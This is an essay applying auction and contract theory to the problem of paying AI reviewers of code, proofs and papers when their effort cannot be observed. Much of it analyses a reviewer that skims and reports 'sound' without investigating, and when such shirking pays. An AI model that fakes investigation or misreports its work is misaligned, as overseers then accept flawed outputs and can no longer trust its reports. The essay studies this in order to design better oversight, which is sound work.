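# Paying AI reviewers to investigate when their effort cannot be verified

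## The reviewer's problem

AI review is the use of an AI system to check a piece of work, such as a computer program, a mathematical proof or a scientific paper, before anyone relies on it. Much of this work now also comes from AI systems, and it arrives faster than people can read it. The AI developer Anthropic reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that by March 2026 its code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year, and that customers said many of their software changes were skimmed rather than read closely. Adding human readers only partly solves the problem. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) notes that even specialists often find AI-written solutions hard to verify, and that accurately labeling the errors in long arguments takes a lot of time and money.

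The *overseer* is the person or organisation that needs to know whether an output is sound, accepts or rejects it, and sets the payment for checking it. The *reviewer* is the AI system that may investigate the output and then reports on it. *Investigation* is any work that takes effort and leaves the reviewer better informed, such as reading the whole text, running tests, redoing a calculation, or reasoning at length. The problem is that the reviewer can produce a fluent report after only a glance at the output, and a report of "no flaws found" written that way looks much the same as one written after an hour of tests.

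### What checking costs

If investigation were free, the overseer could order as much of it as possible. It is cheap in some settings. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI conference, a large AI research meeting, obtained AI reviews of all 22,977 papers in its 2026 full-review round in under a day, at less than a dollar each. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports costs of about 50 cents per review for two other systems and about one cent for a third. The one-cent system's reviews could not reliably detect errors. It cut each paper down to about 6,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while one of the 50-cent systems took in about 404,000.

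AI review costs more for software than for mathematical proofs. Anthropic's commercial service sends several AI agents through a proposed change and the surrounding code, then checks the problems they suspect against how the code behaves. According to the service's documentation, *Code Review*, a review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), grading 200 proofs eight times each cost $30.07, or about 2 cents per grading, when each grading was a single call to a model. It cost $264.24, or about 17 cents per grading, with a pipeline that splits a proof into blocks and checks them separately. In *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), adding one verifier to one output multiplied the cost by as much as 53.2 and the waiting time by as much as 28.9.

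The extra money can more than double the share of errors a reviewer finds. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) inserted 177 errors into 15 recent astrophysics papers and tested how many a range of AI reviewers found. Two of the reviewers were the same model with the same tools and differed only in their instructions. One was given a single sentence asking for a referee report. It cost $0.33 and took 1.4 minutes per paper, and it found 28.8% of the errors. The other was given nearly 6,000 words of directions on what to check and how. It cost $1.73 and took 8.7 minutes per paper, and it found 61.0%. According to the logs, the gap arose because the cheaper reviewer only read the paper and replied, while the more expensive one also wrote and ran 21 programs to check the papers' figures and formulas. On a second set of papers, in machine learning, the same change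 of instructions raised detection from 34.4% to 73.3%.

Still, spending is a poor measure of what a reviewer has learned. In the astrophysics test, a single call to a different model, GPT-5.5, found 60.5% of the errors with the one-sentence prompt. Such calls cost $0.45 on average across the three models tried. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of AI systems that check citations, reports that multi-step versions cost two to five times as much as single calls without a proportional gain. Ro and colleagues found that more verification sometimes made the final answers worse, because redundant checks introduced conflicting judgements.

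*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of spending about 128,000 tokens to check a solution to a university competition problem, while rejecting no more than 5% of valid solutions. Repeatedly asking a model for a verdict on the whole solution caught 41.4% of the invalid ones. Having the model first propose specific errors and then test each one caught 86.2%. How well a reviewer checks therefore depends partly on its method, so an overseer can't judge it from the token count alone, even if that count is exact.

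### A worked example

For example, an overseer has one output, and based on past experience, the chance that it is flawed is 0.1. Accepting the output is worth 20 if it is sound and −100 if it is flawed, while rejecting it is worth 0 either way. Investigating costs 1 and reveals whether the output is flawed.

| Policy | If sound (0.9) | If flawed (0.1) | Expected payoff, before any cost of investigation |
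|---|---|---|---|
| Reject without review | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept without review | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Investigate, then accept only if sound | 20 | 0 | 18 |

Without a review, the overseer should accept, because accepting has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 and rejecting yields 0. With a review, the overseer still gets 20 in nine cases out of ten and avoids the loss of 100 in the tenth, so the expected payoff is 18. The *value of information* is how much learning something before choosing raises a decision-maker's expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of learning it. Here it is 18 − 8 = 10, all of which comes from the one case in ten where the investigation changes the decision. Investigating costs 1, so it leaves the overseer and reviewer together better off by 9.

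The value of information depends on the probability *p* that the output is flawed. Accepting without review is worth 20 − 120*p*, which is positive when *p* is below one sixth. In that range, information is worth 100*p*. Above it, the overseer would reject by default, so information is worth 20(1 − *p*), the gain from accepting sound outputs that would otherwise be rejected. The value peaks at about 16.7 when *p* is one sixth, where an uninformed overseer is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. When only one output in a hundred is flawed, information is worth exactly the 1 it costs.

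Real investigations are sometimes wrong. If a reviewer finds a fraction *d* of the flaws and wrongly condemns a fraction *f* of the sound outputs, and the overseer follows its reports, information is worth 10*d* − 18*f*. With no false alarms, the two detection rates from the astrophysics papers would be worth about 2.9 and 6.1, though the comparison is loose because those rates are for inserted errors and the example concerns whole outputs. False alarms weigh heavily in the formula because sound outputs are common. Nie and colleagues considered the opposite case, a search for rare valid proofs among many bad ones, and also strictly limited false rejections, since each one may discard a discovery. The example assumes that investigation is always right because the payment problem arises even without honest mistakes.

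### Payment, hidden action and hidden knowledge

The overseer collects the 10 and the reviewer bears the 1, so the overseer has to offer something in return. A *payment rule* is an announced rule that sets the payment based on reports and any later evidence. The payment may be money to a company that sells reviews, as when Anthropic bills its customers for the tokens a review uses. It may be training reward, the score that steers a model towards some behaviours and away from others, as when Nie and colleagues trained the part of their system that judges proposed errors. Or it may be a promise to give a deployed model something later if its report turns out to be good.

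The simplest payment rule is a flat fee of 2 per report. A reviewer that investigates keeps 1 after its costs, while one that skips the work and reports "sound" keeps 2. The lazy report is hard to catch because it is true nine times out of ten, and a careful reviewer would report "sound" just as often. An overseer who trusts the lazy reviewer accepts everything, earns 8 and pays 2, leaving 6, which is worse than having no reviewer. With a careful reviewer at the same fee, the overseer would have 16 left.

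Economists call this *hidden action*, or *moral hazard*, where one party takes an action that matters to another who cannot observe it. The textbook case is the driver who takes less care once insured. For a reviewer, the hidden action is the amount of investigation. Zubeldia and colleagues could see that one of their reviewers had run no checks because they kept and read the full logs, but an overseer who receives only the finished report cannot see this. *Unverifiable effort* is investigation whose amount the overseer cannot observe well enough to base payment on it. User feedback does not solve this problem by itself. Anthropic's customers can mark each finding as useful or wrong, and the company uses the marks to tune its reviewer, but there is no finding to mark when the review misses a bug.

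A second difficulty is *hidden knowledge*, or *adverse selection*, in which one party knows something relevant that the other does not, typically before they strike a deal. A company that sells reviews may know how good its reviewer is, or how much it costs to run, when the buyer does not. Reviewers can differ greatly in quality. Given the same one-sentence prompt and the same astrophysics papers, the best and worst of three leading models differed by almost 49 percentage points in the share of errors they found. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay both the same, and the weaker one may well cost less to run. Investigation then creates more hidden knowledge, because the reviewer knows what it found and the overseer does not. The payment rule therefore has to make both investigating and reporting honestly worthwhile, and a rule can do one without the other.

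An obvious remedy is to give the reviewer a stake in the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a related case, in which a human worker hands a task to an AI system and decides how hard to check the answer, while the employer judges only by outcomes. The worker weighs the effort of checking against what they personally gain from success and lose from failure, so the amount of checking depends on the worker's stakes, which may differ from the employer's. In the model, an arbitrarily small difference in skill at checking can mean that one worker verifies the AI's answer and another passes it on unread.

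The example also has a jump, for the simpler reason that investigation there is all or nothing. If the reviewer receives a share *k* of whatever the overseer gains or loses, reporting "sound" without investigating is worth 8*k* to the reviewer, and investigating is worth 18*k* − 1. The reviewer therefore switches from no investigation to full investigation when *k* rises above 0.1.

But a reviewer with an 11% share would owe the overseer 11 whenever it let a flawed output through, and it may be unable to pay. *Limited liability* is the condition that a payment cannot fall below some floor, usually zero, so the overseer cannot make a reviewer pay for its errors. With a floor of zero, the reviewer in the example gets its share of the 20 when the overseer accepts a sound output and nothing otherwise. Reporting "sound" without looking is now worth 18*k*, and investigating is worth 18*k* − 1.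 No share would make investigating worthwhile, because the reviewer gets nothing for a flawed output whether or not it catches the flaw. The overseer would have to reward the reviewer for catching flaws.

### The comparison with auctions

A company bidding for the right to drill on a tract of land can commission a geological survey first, and neither the seller nor the rival bidders need know whether it did. This is a familiar situation in auction theory, and economists call it *covert information acquisition*, meaning learning that happens before bidding or reporting and that nobody else observes. *Information in Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2006) surveys research that treats what participants know as something they choose, partly in response to the rules, whereas older theory took it as given. A reviewer deciding whether to run the tests is in a similar position to the company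 deciding whether to pay for the survey.

What a bidder can learn depends on whether the value is private or common. A *private value* differs between bidders and concerns only the bidder who holds it, like the pleasure a buyer would get from a painting hung at home. A *common value* is the same for all bidders, but none of them knows it, like the amount of oil under the tract. The soundness of an AI-written output is closer to a common value because it does not depend on who reviews it, though the effort needed to assess it can differ between reviewers.

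Three auction formats recur in this literature. In a *first-price auction*, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A *second-price auction* works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an *ascending auction*, the price rises publicly until one bidder remains, who pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. The format can change how much bidders find it worthwhile to learn before bidding, even when the object and the cost of studying it stay the same.

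## How auction rules change what bidders learn

Models of covert learning in auctions mostly follow the timeline in Shi (2007), *Optimal Auctions with Information Acquisition*. The seller announces the rules. Each bidder then decides in private how much to learn, sees the result, and chooses whether to take part. Those who take part submit bids, and the rules determine who wins and what each bidder pays. Since the rules come first, bidders can work out what information would be worth under them before acquiring it. Changing the rules may therefore change what bidders know as well as how they bid.

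Players cannot react to a rival's learning if they cannot see it. *Relevant Decision Problems and Value of Information* (Yang, 2018) therefore measures the value of information to one player in a game by holding the other players' strategies fixed while that player's information changes. But some learning is visible. *Information Acquisition in Auctions* (Hernando-Veciana, 2006) gives the example of bidders for oil tracts, who use exploratory drills that anyone can see, so their rivals may bid differently.

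In a review, too, the payment rule is set first, then the reviewer investigates and reports, and then the overseer decides. Unlike a bidder, though, a reviewer has a stake in the outcome only if the payment rule creates one. To apply the auction results to reviews, suppose that the reviewer takes a share *k* of the overseer's gains and losses, as in the earlier worked example, and that it can pay its part of the losses.

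### When accuracy is worth more

To explain why some auction rules give bidders a stronger reason to learn than others, Persico (2000), in *Information Acquisition in Auctions*, starts from a single decision-maker who chooses an action *a* and receives a payoff *u*(*v*, *a*) that also depends on an unknown state *v*. The decision-maker sees only a reading *x* from a signal about *v*, and can pay to make the signal more informative. For a bidder, *v* is the value of the object and *a* is the bid. For a reviewer, *v* might be the severity of the worst flaw in an output, and *a* the strength of the warning in the report.

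Persico's result requires two conditions. First, the payoff must have the *single-crossing property*, which means that if a higher action is worthwhile in some state, it is also worthwhile in every higher state. For example, if a moderate flaw justifies a strong warning, so does a severe one. Second, the signal must be *affiliated* with the state, which means that a higher reading makes higher states relatively more likely. When both conditions hold, the best action rises with the reading. Athey and Levin (2001), in *The Value of Information in Monotone Decision Problems*, list production, investment and search among the many economic problems with this structure.

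The oldest test of whether one signal is better than another, from the statistician David Blackwell, requires the better signal to be worth at least as much in every decision problem, so it leaves many pairs of signals unranked. Persico uses a less demanding order, *accuracy*, which Lehmann introduced in 1988. For any reading *x* of one signal and any state *v*, the matching reading of a second signal is the one at the same percentile in that state. The second signal is more accurate if, for every *x*, the matching reading never falls as *v* rises. Its readings then tend to be higher than the first signal's when the state is high and lower when the state is low. Persico's *Information Acquisition in Affiliated Decision Problems* (1996) shows that accuracy is exactly the right order for affiliated, single-crossing problems, and that Blackwell's order is a special case of it.

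In an example from Hernando-Veciana's paper, the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a bidder's signal equals the true value with probability *η* and is pure noise otherwise. After a reading of 0.9, a bidder with *η* = 0.2 should estimate the value at 0.58, and one with *η* = 0.8 should estimate it at 0.82. After a reading of 0.1, the estimates are 0.42 and 0.18. Better information spreads the estimates out. Chi (2014), in *The Value of Information and Dispersion*, proves in general that one signal is more precise than another in Lehmann's sense if and only if it produces more dispersed predictions.

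If the reading *x* rises slightly and the decision-maker raises the action to match, the payoff changes by *g*(*v*, *x*), where *v* is the true state. This change is negative in low states, where the higher action is a mistake, and positive in high states. The average of *g* over the states still possible after reading *x* is zero, because otherwise a different action would have been better. A more accurate signal raises the reading in high states relative to low ones, so it raises the action mainly where that helps. The gain from a little more accuracy is the average of the product of *g* and this shift in the reading.

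One problem is more *risk-sensitive* than another if its *g* minus the other's changes sign once, from negative to positive, as the state rises. In the more risk-sensitive problem, acting on a high reading does more harm if the reading is misleading and more good if it is correct. Nobody has to dislike risk for this to hold. The difference between the two *g*'s averages zero and is negative in the low states, where the push is smaller, so multiplying it by the push gives a positive average. Extra accuracy is therefore worth more in the more risk-sensitive problem, which is Persico's theorem. Athey and Levin extend the method to other monotone problems and use it to show that a monopolist wants less information about its marginal cost than a social planner would.

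Under a flat fee, a reviewer's *g* is zero in every state, so it gains nothing from being accurate. *g* is also zero if the reviewer gets a bonus whenever the output later proves sound, whatever the reviewer reported, or if it gets a share of the overseer's gains but the overseer would accept the output regardless of the report. When the report does affect the decision, doubling the reviewer's share doubles both *g* and the value to the reviewer of any improvement in accuracy. How hard a reviewer will look therefore depends on how much the difference in pay between one report and another varies with the truth, and average pay is a poor guide to it.

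### First-price against second-price auctions

In Persico's main application, bidders learn more in a first-price auction than in a second-price one when their information is affiliated, meaning that a high estimate by one makes high estimates by the others more likely. The reason is easiest to see with two bidders whose readings are connected only through a common value *v*. Each bids more after a higher reading. Let *f*(*x*|*v*) be the probability density of the rival's reading at *x* when the value is *v*, and *F*(*x*|*v*) the probability that the rival's reading is no higher than *x*. Let *b*₁(*x*) and *b*₂(*x*) be the equilibrium bids in the first-price and second-price auctions.

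Suppose a bidder raises its bid slightly, as if its reading had been a little above *x*. In the second-price auction this matters only if the rival's reading is right at *x*. The bidder then wins where it would have lost, and gains *v* − *b*₂(*x*). In the first-price auction the bidder also picks up those extra wins, but it pays a little more in every case it would have won anyway. The two effects on its payoff are:

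- second-price: (*v* − *b*₂(*x*)) *f*(*x*|*v*)
- first-price: (*v* − *b*₁(*x*)) *f*(*x*|*v*) − *b*₁′(*x*) *F*(*x*|*v*)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

*F*(*x*|*v*) × [(*b*₂(*x*) − *b*₁(*x*)) × *f*(*x*|*v*)/*F*(*x*|*v*) − *b*₁′(*x*)].

First-price bidders bid less because they pay what they bid, so *b*₂ − *b*₁ is positive. Affiliation makes the ratio *f*/*F* rise with *v*. The bracket is therefore negative when the value is low and positive when it is high, which makes the first-price auction more risk-sensitive. When the object is worth little, the rival has probably seen a low reading and bid low. A first-price bidder who bids high on a misleading reading then overpays, because a much smaller bid would have won. In a second-price auction, the rival's low bid would have set the price, so the mistake would have cost less. Information therefore helps a first-price bidder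 judge the rival's bid as well as the object.

If the values are private and independent, a bidder's own reading reveals nothing about the rival. The ratio *f*/*F* is then the same for every *v*, so the bracket cannot change sign. Since the whole expression averages zero, the bracket must be zero, and both auctions give the same incentive to learn. Shi credits this result to Stegeman (1996), *Participation costs and efficient auctions*, and Bobkova (2021), in *Information Choice in Auctions*, credits Hausch and Li with it as well. Bobkova also notes that Matthews found in 1977 that the formats tie in pure common-value auctions if this ratio does not depend on the value.

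A two-bidder example shows first-price and second-price auctions rewarding learning equally. Each bidder has a private value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the rival knows hers. She bids her value in the second-price auction and half of it in the first-price auction. A bidder who estimates his own value at *v* then expects a profit of *v*²/2 in either auction. If he has learned nothing, his estimate is 0.5 and he expects 1/8. If he knows his value, he expects 1/6 on average. Information is therefore worth 1/24, or about 0.042, to him in both auctions. His learning raises total surplus by the same amount, because the winner's expected value for the object rises from 5/8 to 2/3. Stegeman shows that the second-price auction has an efficient equilibrium far more generally, including when bidders differ and can invest in information, while the first-price auction may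 have none even when bidders are alike.

Extra learning can also change which format earns the seller more. Milgrom and Weber's classic result ranks the second-price auction above the first-price auction when values are affiliated and bidders' information is fixed. Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, constructs a case in which bidders choose how much to learn and the first-price auction earns more. This reversal holds for particular equilibria, so it does not establish a new ranking.

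A lone reviewer with a share *k* resembles the second-price bidder. Its report can determine whether the overseer accepts the output, but does not change what an accepted output is worth. The reviewer would have the first-price bidder's additional reason to learn only if its payment also depended on other reviewers' reports and the reviewers' evidence were correlated. Such a payment should produce more investigation, though reviewers might spend some of the extra effort predicting each other's reports.

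Bobkova's paper is about where bidders direct their effort. In her model, the value of the object is the sum of a component common to both bidders and a private one, and each bidder can study one of the two. For an acquirer in a takeover, the target's stand-alone value is common and the fit with the acquirer's own research is private. When the components are independent and uniformly distributed, the outcome depends on which one the bidders study. If both study the private component, the object always goes to the bidder who values it more. If both study the common component, that happens only half the time.

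She finds that bidders in a second-price auction study only the private component. To see why, suppose both bidders studied the common component, so that their bids tended to move together. If one switched to the private component and kept the same pattern of bids, that bidder would still win half the time, and the objects won would have the same average value. But the losing bid, which sets the price, would be lower on average. For example, if bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average losing bid is 1/2 when the two bids always coincide and 1/3 when they are independent. Under some further assumptions about costs, first-price bidders spend more effort on the common component than second-price bidders do, and never learn more about the private one.

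Economists would count that effort on the common component as waste, because it does not help allocate the object to the bidder who values it most. But the common component of a review is the output's soundness, which is mainly what the overseer wants to know. Bobkova's result suggests that if reviewers competed for outputs in a second-price auction, they would study what mattered only to themselves, such as how much compute the job would take, and would not examine whether the output was sound.

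### Prices near the average value

The price also affects how much information is worth, even when there is only one bidder. Suppose an object is worth 0 or 1 to a buyer with equal probability, and its price is fixed at *p*. A buyer who knows the value buys only when it is 1, and has an expected profit of (1 − *p*)/2. A buyer who does not know the value buys only if *p* is below 0.5, for an expected profit of 0.5 − *p*. Perfect information is therefore worth *p*/2 at prices up to 0.5 and (1 − *p*)/2 above that.

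| Price | Expected payoff without information | Expected payoff with information | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The buyer is best off at a price of 0.1 but has little reason to learn at that price, because buying without information can lose no more than 0.1. At 0.9, the buyer would not buy without information, and even good news would bring a profit of only 0.1. More generally, Shi proves that in auctions with a *reserve price*, the lowest bid the seller will accept, the incentive to learn grows as the reserve price approaches the average value from either side.

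Costly learning changes the price a seller should set. Suppose learning costs the buyer 0.1, so the buyer learns only at prices between 0.2 and 0.8. If information were free, the seller could charge 1, sell half the time and earn 0.5 on average. With costly learning, nobody would buy at that price. The seller does best by charging 0.8, which leaves the buyer just enough profit to cover the cost of learning, and earns 0.4 on average. Shi finds that with one buyer and normally distributed values, the best price is always lower than the usual price, meaning the best price when the buyer's information is fixed. When the usual price is above the average value, the buyer will buy only after good news, so the seller cuts the price to encourage learning. When the usual price is below the average value, the buyer would buy without learning and might decide not to after learning, so the seller cuts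 the price to discourage it. With several bidders, under certain conditions, the best reserve price lies between the average value and the usual reserve.

More learning isn't always good for society, either. The seller in Shi's model has no use for the object, so in the example a sale never does harm and information has no social value. Yet a buyer facing a price of 0.4 would pay up to 0.2 for that information. Shi shows that in standard auctions with a reserve price below the average value, bidders generally learn more than is socially worthwhile.

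The overseer's doubt about an output gives a reviewer a reason to investigate, much as a price near the average gives a bidder a reason to learn more. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer with an 11% share investigates outputs whose chance of being flawed is between about 9% and 55%. It would approve outputs below that range and condemn those above it without examining either. If a batch had a flaw rate of 2%, the reviewer would examine none of it, even though investigation would be worth twice its cost to the overseer and reviewer together. The overseer would get more investigation for the same share by sending the reviewer outputs whose quality is in doubt.

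### Sales that may fall through

A bidder's information is also worth less if the auction's result may not count. *Auction Equilibrium with Costly Information Acquisition* (Guzman and Kolstad, 1997) studies a first-price auction in which each bidder can pay a personal cost *c* to discover their private value. Those who don't pay bid the average value and expect no profit. Those who pay expect a gross profit Π, which comes entirely from discovering a value above the average and shrinks as more rivals become informed. Each bidder pays for the information if Π is at least their *c*.

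Guzman and Kolstad then add a chance *α* that the seller is not really willing to sell. A bidder now learns only if (1 − *α*)Π is at least *c*, because the bidder bears the cost even if the sale is false. As *α* rises, bidders with high costs stop learning first, and the bids carry less information. At some level of *α* below 1, nobody learns. For example, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the only informed bidder expects a gross profit of 0.125. If the lowest learning cost is 0.05, all learning stops once the chance of a false sale reaches 60%.

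The equilibrium is an approximation suited to large numbers of bidders, used because the exact one is very hard to compute. The effect of *α* does not depend on this approximation, because any decision-maker's gain from information shrinks in the same proportion if the decision might not take effect.

This auction result is the closest to the case of a reviewer that doubts anyone will act on its report. In the worked example, investigating costs the reviewer 1 and raises its expected payment by 10*k*, which is 1.1 when its share *k* is 11%. If the overseer ignores the report and accepts the output with probability *α*, the gain falls to 1.1(1 − *α*), so a 10% chance of being ignored is enough to stop the reviewer from investigating. With a share of 20%, the gain starts at 2, and the reviewer would still investigate as long as the chance of being ignored stayed below 50%. An overseer who often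 overrides or skips reports would have to pay larger shares for the same work and convince the reviewer that the remaining reports count.

### Learning midway

In a sealed-bid auction, a bidder must decide whether to learn her value before she knows if learning it will matter. An ascending auction reveals some of that information during the bidding. Compte and Jehiel (2000), in *On the virtues of the ascending price auction*, compare the two formats when values are private. One bidder does not know her value but can pay to learn it at any moment, while the others already know theirs. They find that she waits until only one rival is left before learning. Until then, she may stay in at prices well above her expected value, because she can still learn her actual value later and drop out at no loss if it is too low.

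In their example, her value is again 0 or 1 with equal chance, learning it costs 0.05, and her rivals' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. While at least two rivals remain, she stays in without learning until the price reaches 0.8, although her expected value is only 0.5. If one rival remains at a price *p* between 0.1 and 0.8, she pays to learn. Half the time her value is 1, and she then expects to win with a profit of (1 − *p*)/2, so learning is worth (1 − *p*)/4. This equals the cost of learning when *p* is 0.8. Below 0.1 she waits, because the most she can lose by winning without knowing her value is too small to justify the cost.

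In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the same bidder would have to decide at the start whether to learn her value. With one rival, learning is worth 0.125 to her. With nine rivals it is worth just under 0.05, so she doesn't learn, bids 0.5 and almost always loses. In the ascending auction with nine rivals, she still has about a 44% chance of reaching the stage where learning is worth its cost. Compte and Jehiel show that the ascending format always yields higher expected welfare in their setting, and higher revenue once there are enough bidders.

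By the same logic, a reviewer that can wait for other results will spend its effort more selectively. It might skip laborious tests if a quick automatic check has already led the overseer to reject the output, and run them if the decision still depends on its report. With sealed reports, it has to choose at the start, and may decide that the tests are too unlikely to affect the outcome to be worth running.

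The advantage of open bidding is less certain when values have a common component. Hernando-Veciana reports that, with affiliated signals, an argument adapted from Persico's implies that bidders have a stronger incentive to learn in a sealed-bid auction when rivals cannot observe their learning. In an open auction, a bidder who expects to infer rivals' information as they drop out has less need to gather its own. In Hernando-Veciana's own model, where rivals can see who learns and bidders' information is independent, the sealed-bid auction also leads to more learning about the common component. The open auction leads to more learning about the private component, at least when there are enough bidders.

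Because soundness is closer to a common value, reviewers who read one another's reports before finishing their own may well investigate less. The overseer would want to reveal that a decision is still open without revealing what the others have found. Nikandrova and Pancs (2017), in *Conjugate Information Disclosure in an Auction with Learning*, study this kind of partial disclosure with private values. The first bidder knows his value and bids before the second decides how much to learn. Under some conditions, the seller earns most by disclosing the first bid only in part, for instance by naming two possible bids, one of which is real. The second bidder then learns less than the efficient amount when the first bidder's value is low and more when it is high.

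The seller can also choose what bidders know before bidding starts. For second-price auctions, Dirk Bergemann and colleagues found in 2022 that revenue is highest when the seller reveals low values and lumps high values together. In *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (2026), Tian reports that this rule may stop being optimal, even in very simple cases, if bidders can pay to verify their values afterwards, because disclosure changes what is left to learn. The same complication arises when an overseer passes earlier test results to a reviewer, since the results may point the reviewer to a likely flaw or make it so confident that it stops looking.

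### Studying the rivals

The bidders discussed so far study the object. In *How Competition Shapes Information in Auctions* (Pernoud and Gleyze, 2023), bidders in a second-price auction can also investigate their rivals before deciding how much to learn about their own values. Values are private, so a rival's value doesn't change what the object is worth to the bidder, but it does affect whether the bidder can win at a good price, and therefore whether careful study is worthwhile.

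The strongest rival's bid works like the price in Shi's result. Suppose a bidder's own value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the strongest rival will bid 0.5, knowing that value exactly is worth 0.125. If the rival will bid 0.9, knowing it is worth only 0.005, because the bidder will almost certainly lose. It is also worth 0.005 if the rival will bid 0.1, because the bidder can safely win without knowing the exact value. Pernoud and Gleyze find that bidders assess their toughest rival, then examine their own values closely only in the range where they might be near the rival's. Even when information costs become tiny relative to the value of the object, bidders never become fully informed.

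This hurts the seller because bidders who expect to lose don't find out when their values are high, so they bid close to the average. With three or more bidders, the second-highest bid is then lower than standard theory predicts. Pernoud and Gleyze suggest that something similar may have happened in the US government's 1994–1995 auction of radio spectrum licences. Pacific Telesis already operated in California, and other companies presumed that it would win the Los Angeles licence. That licence sold for $26 per person, while the less profitable Chicago licence sold for $31. These prices are consistent with the theory but don't prove it, since nobody observed how much the losing companies had investigated.

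Attracting another bidder helps the seller less than usual, because each extra rival also discourages the others from learning. Unless there are very few bidders, the seller gains more from a well-chosen reserve price. The seller can also admit a random subset of the interested bidders. A weaker bidder then can't be sure of facing the strong one, so it again has a reason to study its own value. A strong bidder would like to announce itself and scare the others off, and Pernoud and Gleyze think this may be why takeover auctions often forbid bidders to disclose that they are taking part.

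A reviewer can also study its rivals, by guessing which others have received the output and how capable they are. If it knows that a much stronger reviewer will examine the same program and that the overseer will follow the stronger one, it has little reason to run tests, because its own report is unlikely to change the decision. The same would be true if it learned that the overseer had already decided. If the overseer assigned reviewers at random and kept the assignments secret, each reviewer would have to consider that the decision might depend on its report alone.

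## How much competing bidders learn and what the price reveals

When several reviewers examine the same output, the overseer needs to know what their reports reveal together. The matching question in a common-value auction is whether the price ends up close to what the object is worth. Robert Wilson in 1977 and Paul Milgrom in 1979 showed that in first-price auctions, the winning bid approaches the true value as the number of bidders grows, even though no single bidder knows that value. This result requires some signals to be almost conclusive, meaning vastly more likely when the value is high than when it is low, and it assumes that bidders get their signals without spending money or effort.

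### When signals cost money

Steven Matthews dropped the assumption of free signals in *Information Acquisition in Discriminatory Auctions* (1984), which studies a first-price auction. The item has the same unknown value to every bidder, and each chooses how good a signal of that value to buy. *Efficiency and Information Aggregation in Auctions with Costly Information* (Jackson, 1998) reports that the many bidders in Matthews's example together buy too little information to pin down the value, so the price no longer approaches it. The price also doesn't match the best estimate from pooling the signals they bought.

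This follows partly from simple accounting. The object is worth the same to whoever wins it, so the seller's revenue and the bidders' gross profits add up to its value. Bidders will not knowingly spend more on information than they expect to earn. If the object is worth 0.5 on average and a signal costs 0.05, the bidders together will buy at most ten signals on average, however many bidders there are.

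Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz had described a similar difficulty in financial markets, now called the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose a share price already reflected everything that research could uncover. A trader who paid for research would do no better than one who only looked at the price, and would lose the cost of the research. Nobody would do any, so the price would have nothing to reflect. But if the price reflected nothing and research were cheap, a trader could profit by doing some. The paradox is usually resolved by assuming that prices also move for unrelated reasons. The price then reveals the research only in part, and those who did it can earn back its cost.

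An overseer would face the same paradox if it published a running estimate of the chance that an output is flawed and paid reviewers for improving the estimate. If the estimate were always right, reviewers could earn nothing by improving it, so none would do the work that kept it right.

### Jackson's theorem

Jackson turned the paradox into a theorem about *uniform-price auctions*. The seller offers one or more identical objects, each bidder wants one, all winners pay the same price, and nobody pays more than they bid. The second-price auction is an example with a single object. The value *V* of an object is the same for everyone. Both *V* and the price *P* lie between 0 and 1, and a signal about *V* costs *c*. If any bidder buys information in equilibrium, then

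Prob(|*V* − *P*| > *c*/2) ≥ *c*/(2 − *c*).

For the proof, suppose a bidder buys information at cost *c*. The bidder could have bought nothing and bid zero, which cannot lose money, so the expected profit from the auction before subtracting the cost must be at least *c*. This profit is highest if the bidder wins whenever the object is worth more than the price, and only then. The profit is then *V* − *P* when that is positive, and zero otherwise.

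Let *q* be the probability that the price misses the value by more than *c*/2. In those cases the bidder gains at most 1, because *V* and *P* both lie between 0 and 1. In all other cases the bidder gains at most *c*/2. The expected profit is therefore no more than *q* + (1 − *q*)*c*/2, and since it has to cover the cost,

*q* + (1 − *q*)*c*/2 ≥ *c*.

Collecting the terms in *q* gives *q*(1 − *c*/2) ≥ *c*/2, and dividing by 1 − *c*/2 gives the theorem.

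The price is off by more than half the cost of information at least 5.3% of the time when that cost is 0.1, at least 0.5% of the time when it is 0.01, and at least a third of the time when it is 0.5. Actual errors may be much more common. The first step of the proof also implies a stronger result about the average. If overpricing counts as zero, the price must fall short of the value by an average of at least *c*, the cost of information, because underpricing is the informed bidder's only source of profit.

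Jackson's proof does not depend on the number of bidders or the kind of signal they buy. Grossman and Stiglitz assumed that traders take the price as given, but Jackson's bidders may be few and may know that their bids affect the price. Wolfgang Pesendorfer and Jeroen Swinkels showed in 1997 that with free signals, even weak ones, the uniform price approaches the true value as long as the numbers of objects and of losing bidders both grow. By Jackson's theorem, this no longer holds if information has any fixed cost, however small. If nobody buys information, the price has no connection with the value. Jackson and Kremer (2007) also show that in large common-value auctions where winners pay their own bids, the average price stays below the expected value of the objects.

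The theorem extends to a simple market in which reviewers trade on their findings. Suppose an overseer lets each reviewer buy or sell one claim that pays 20 if an output proves sound and nothing otherwise. A reviewer's profit cannot exceed the gap between the claim's price and its eventual payout, so the same proof applies. Investigating costs 1, as in the earlier worked example, which is a twentieth of the maximum payout, so *c* = 0.05. If any reviewer investigates, the price differs from the eventual payout by more than 0.5 at least 2.6% of the time.

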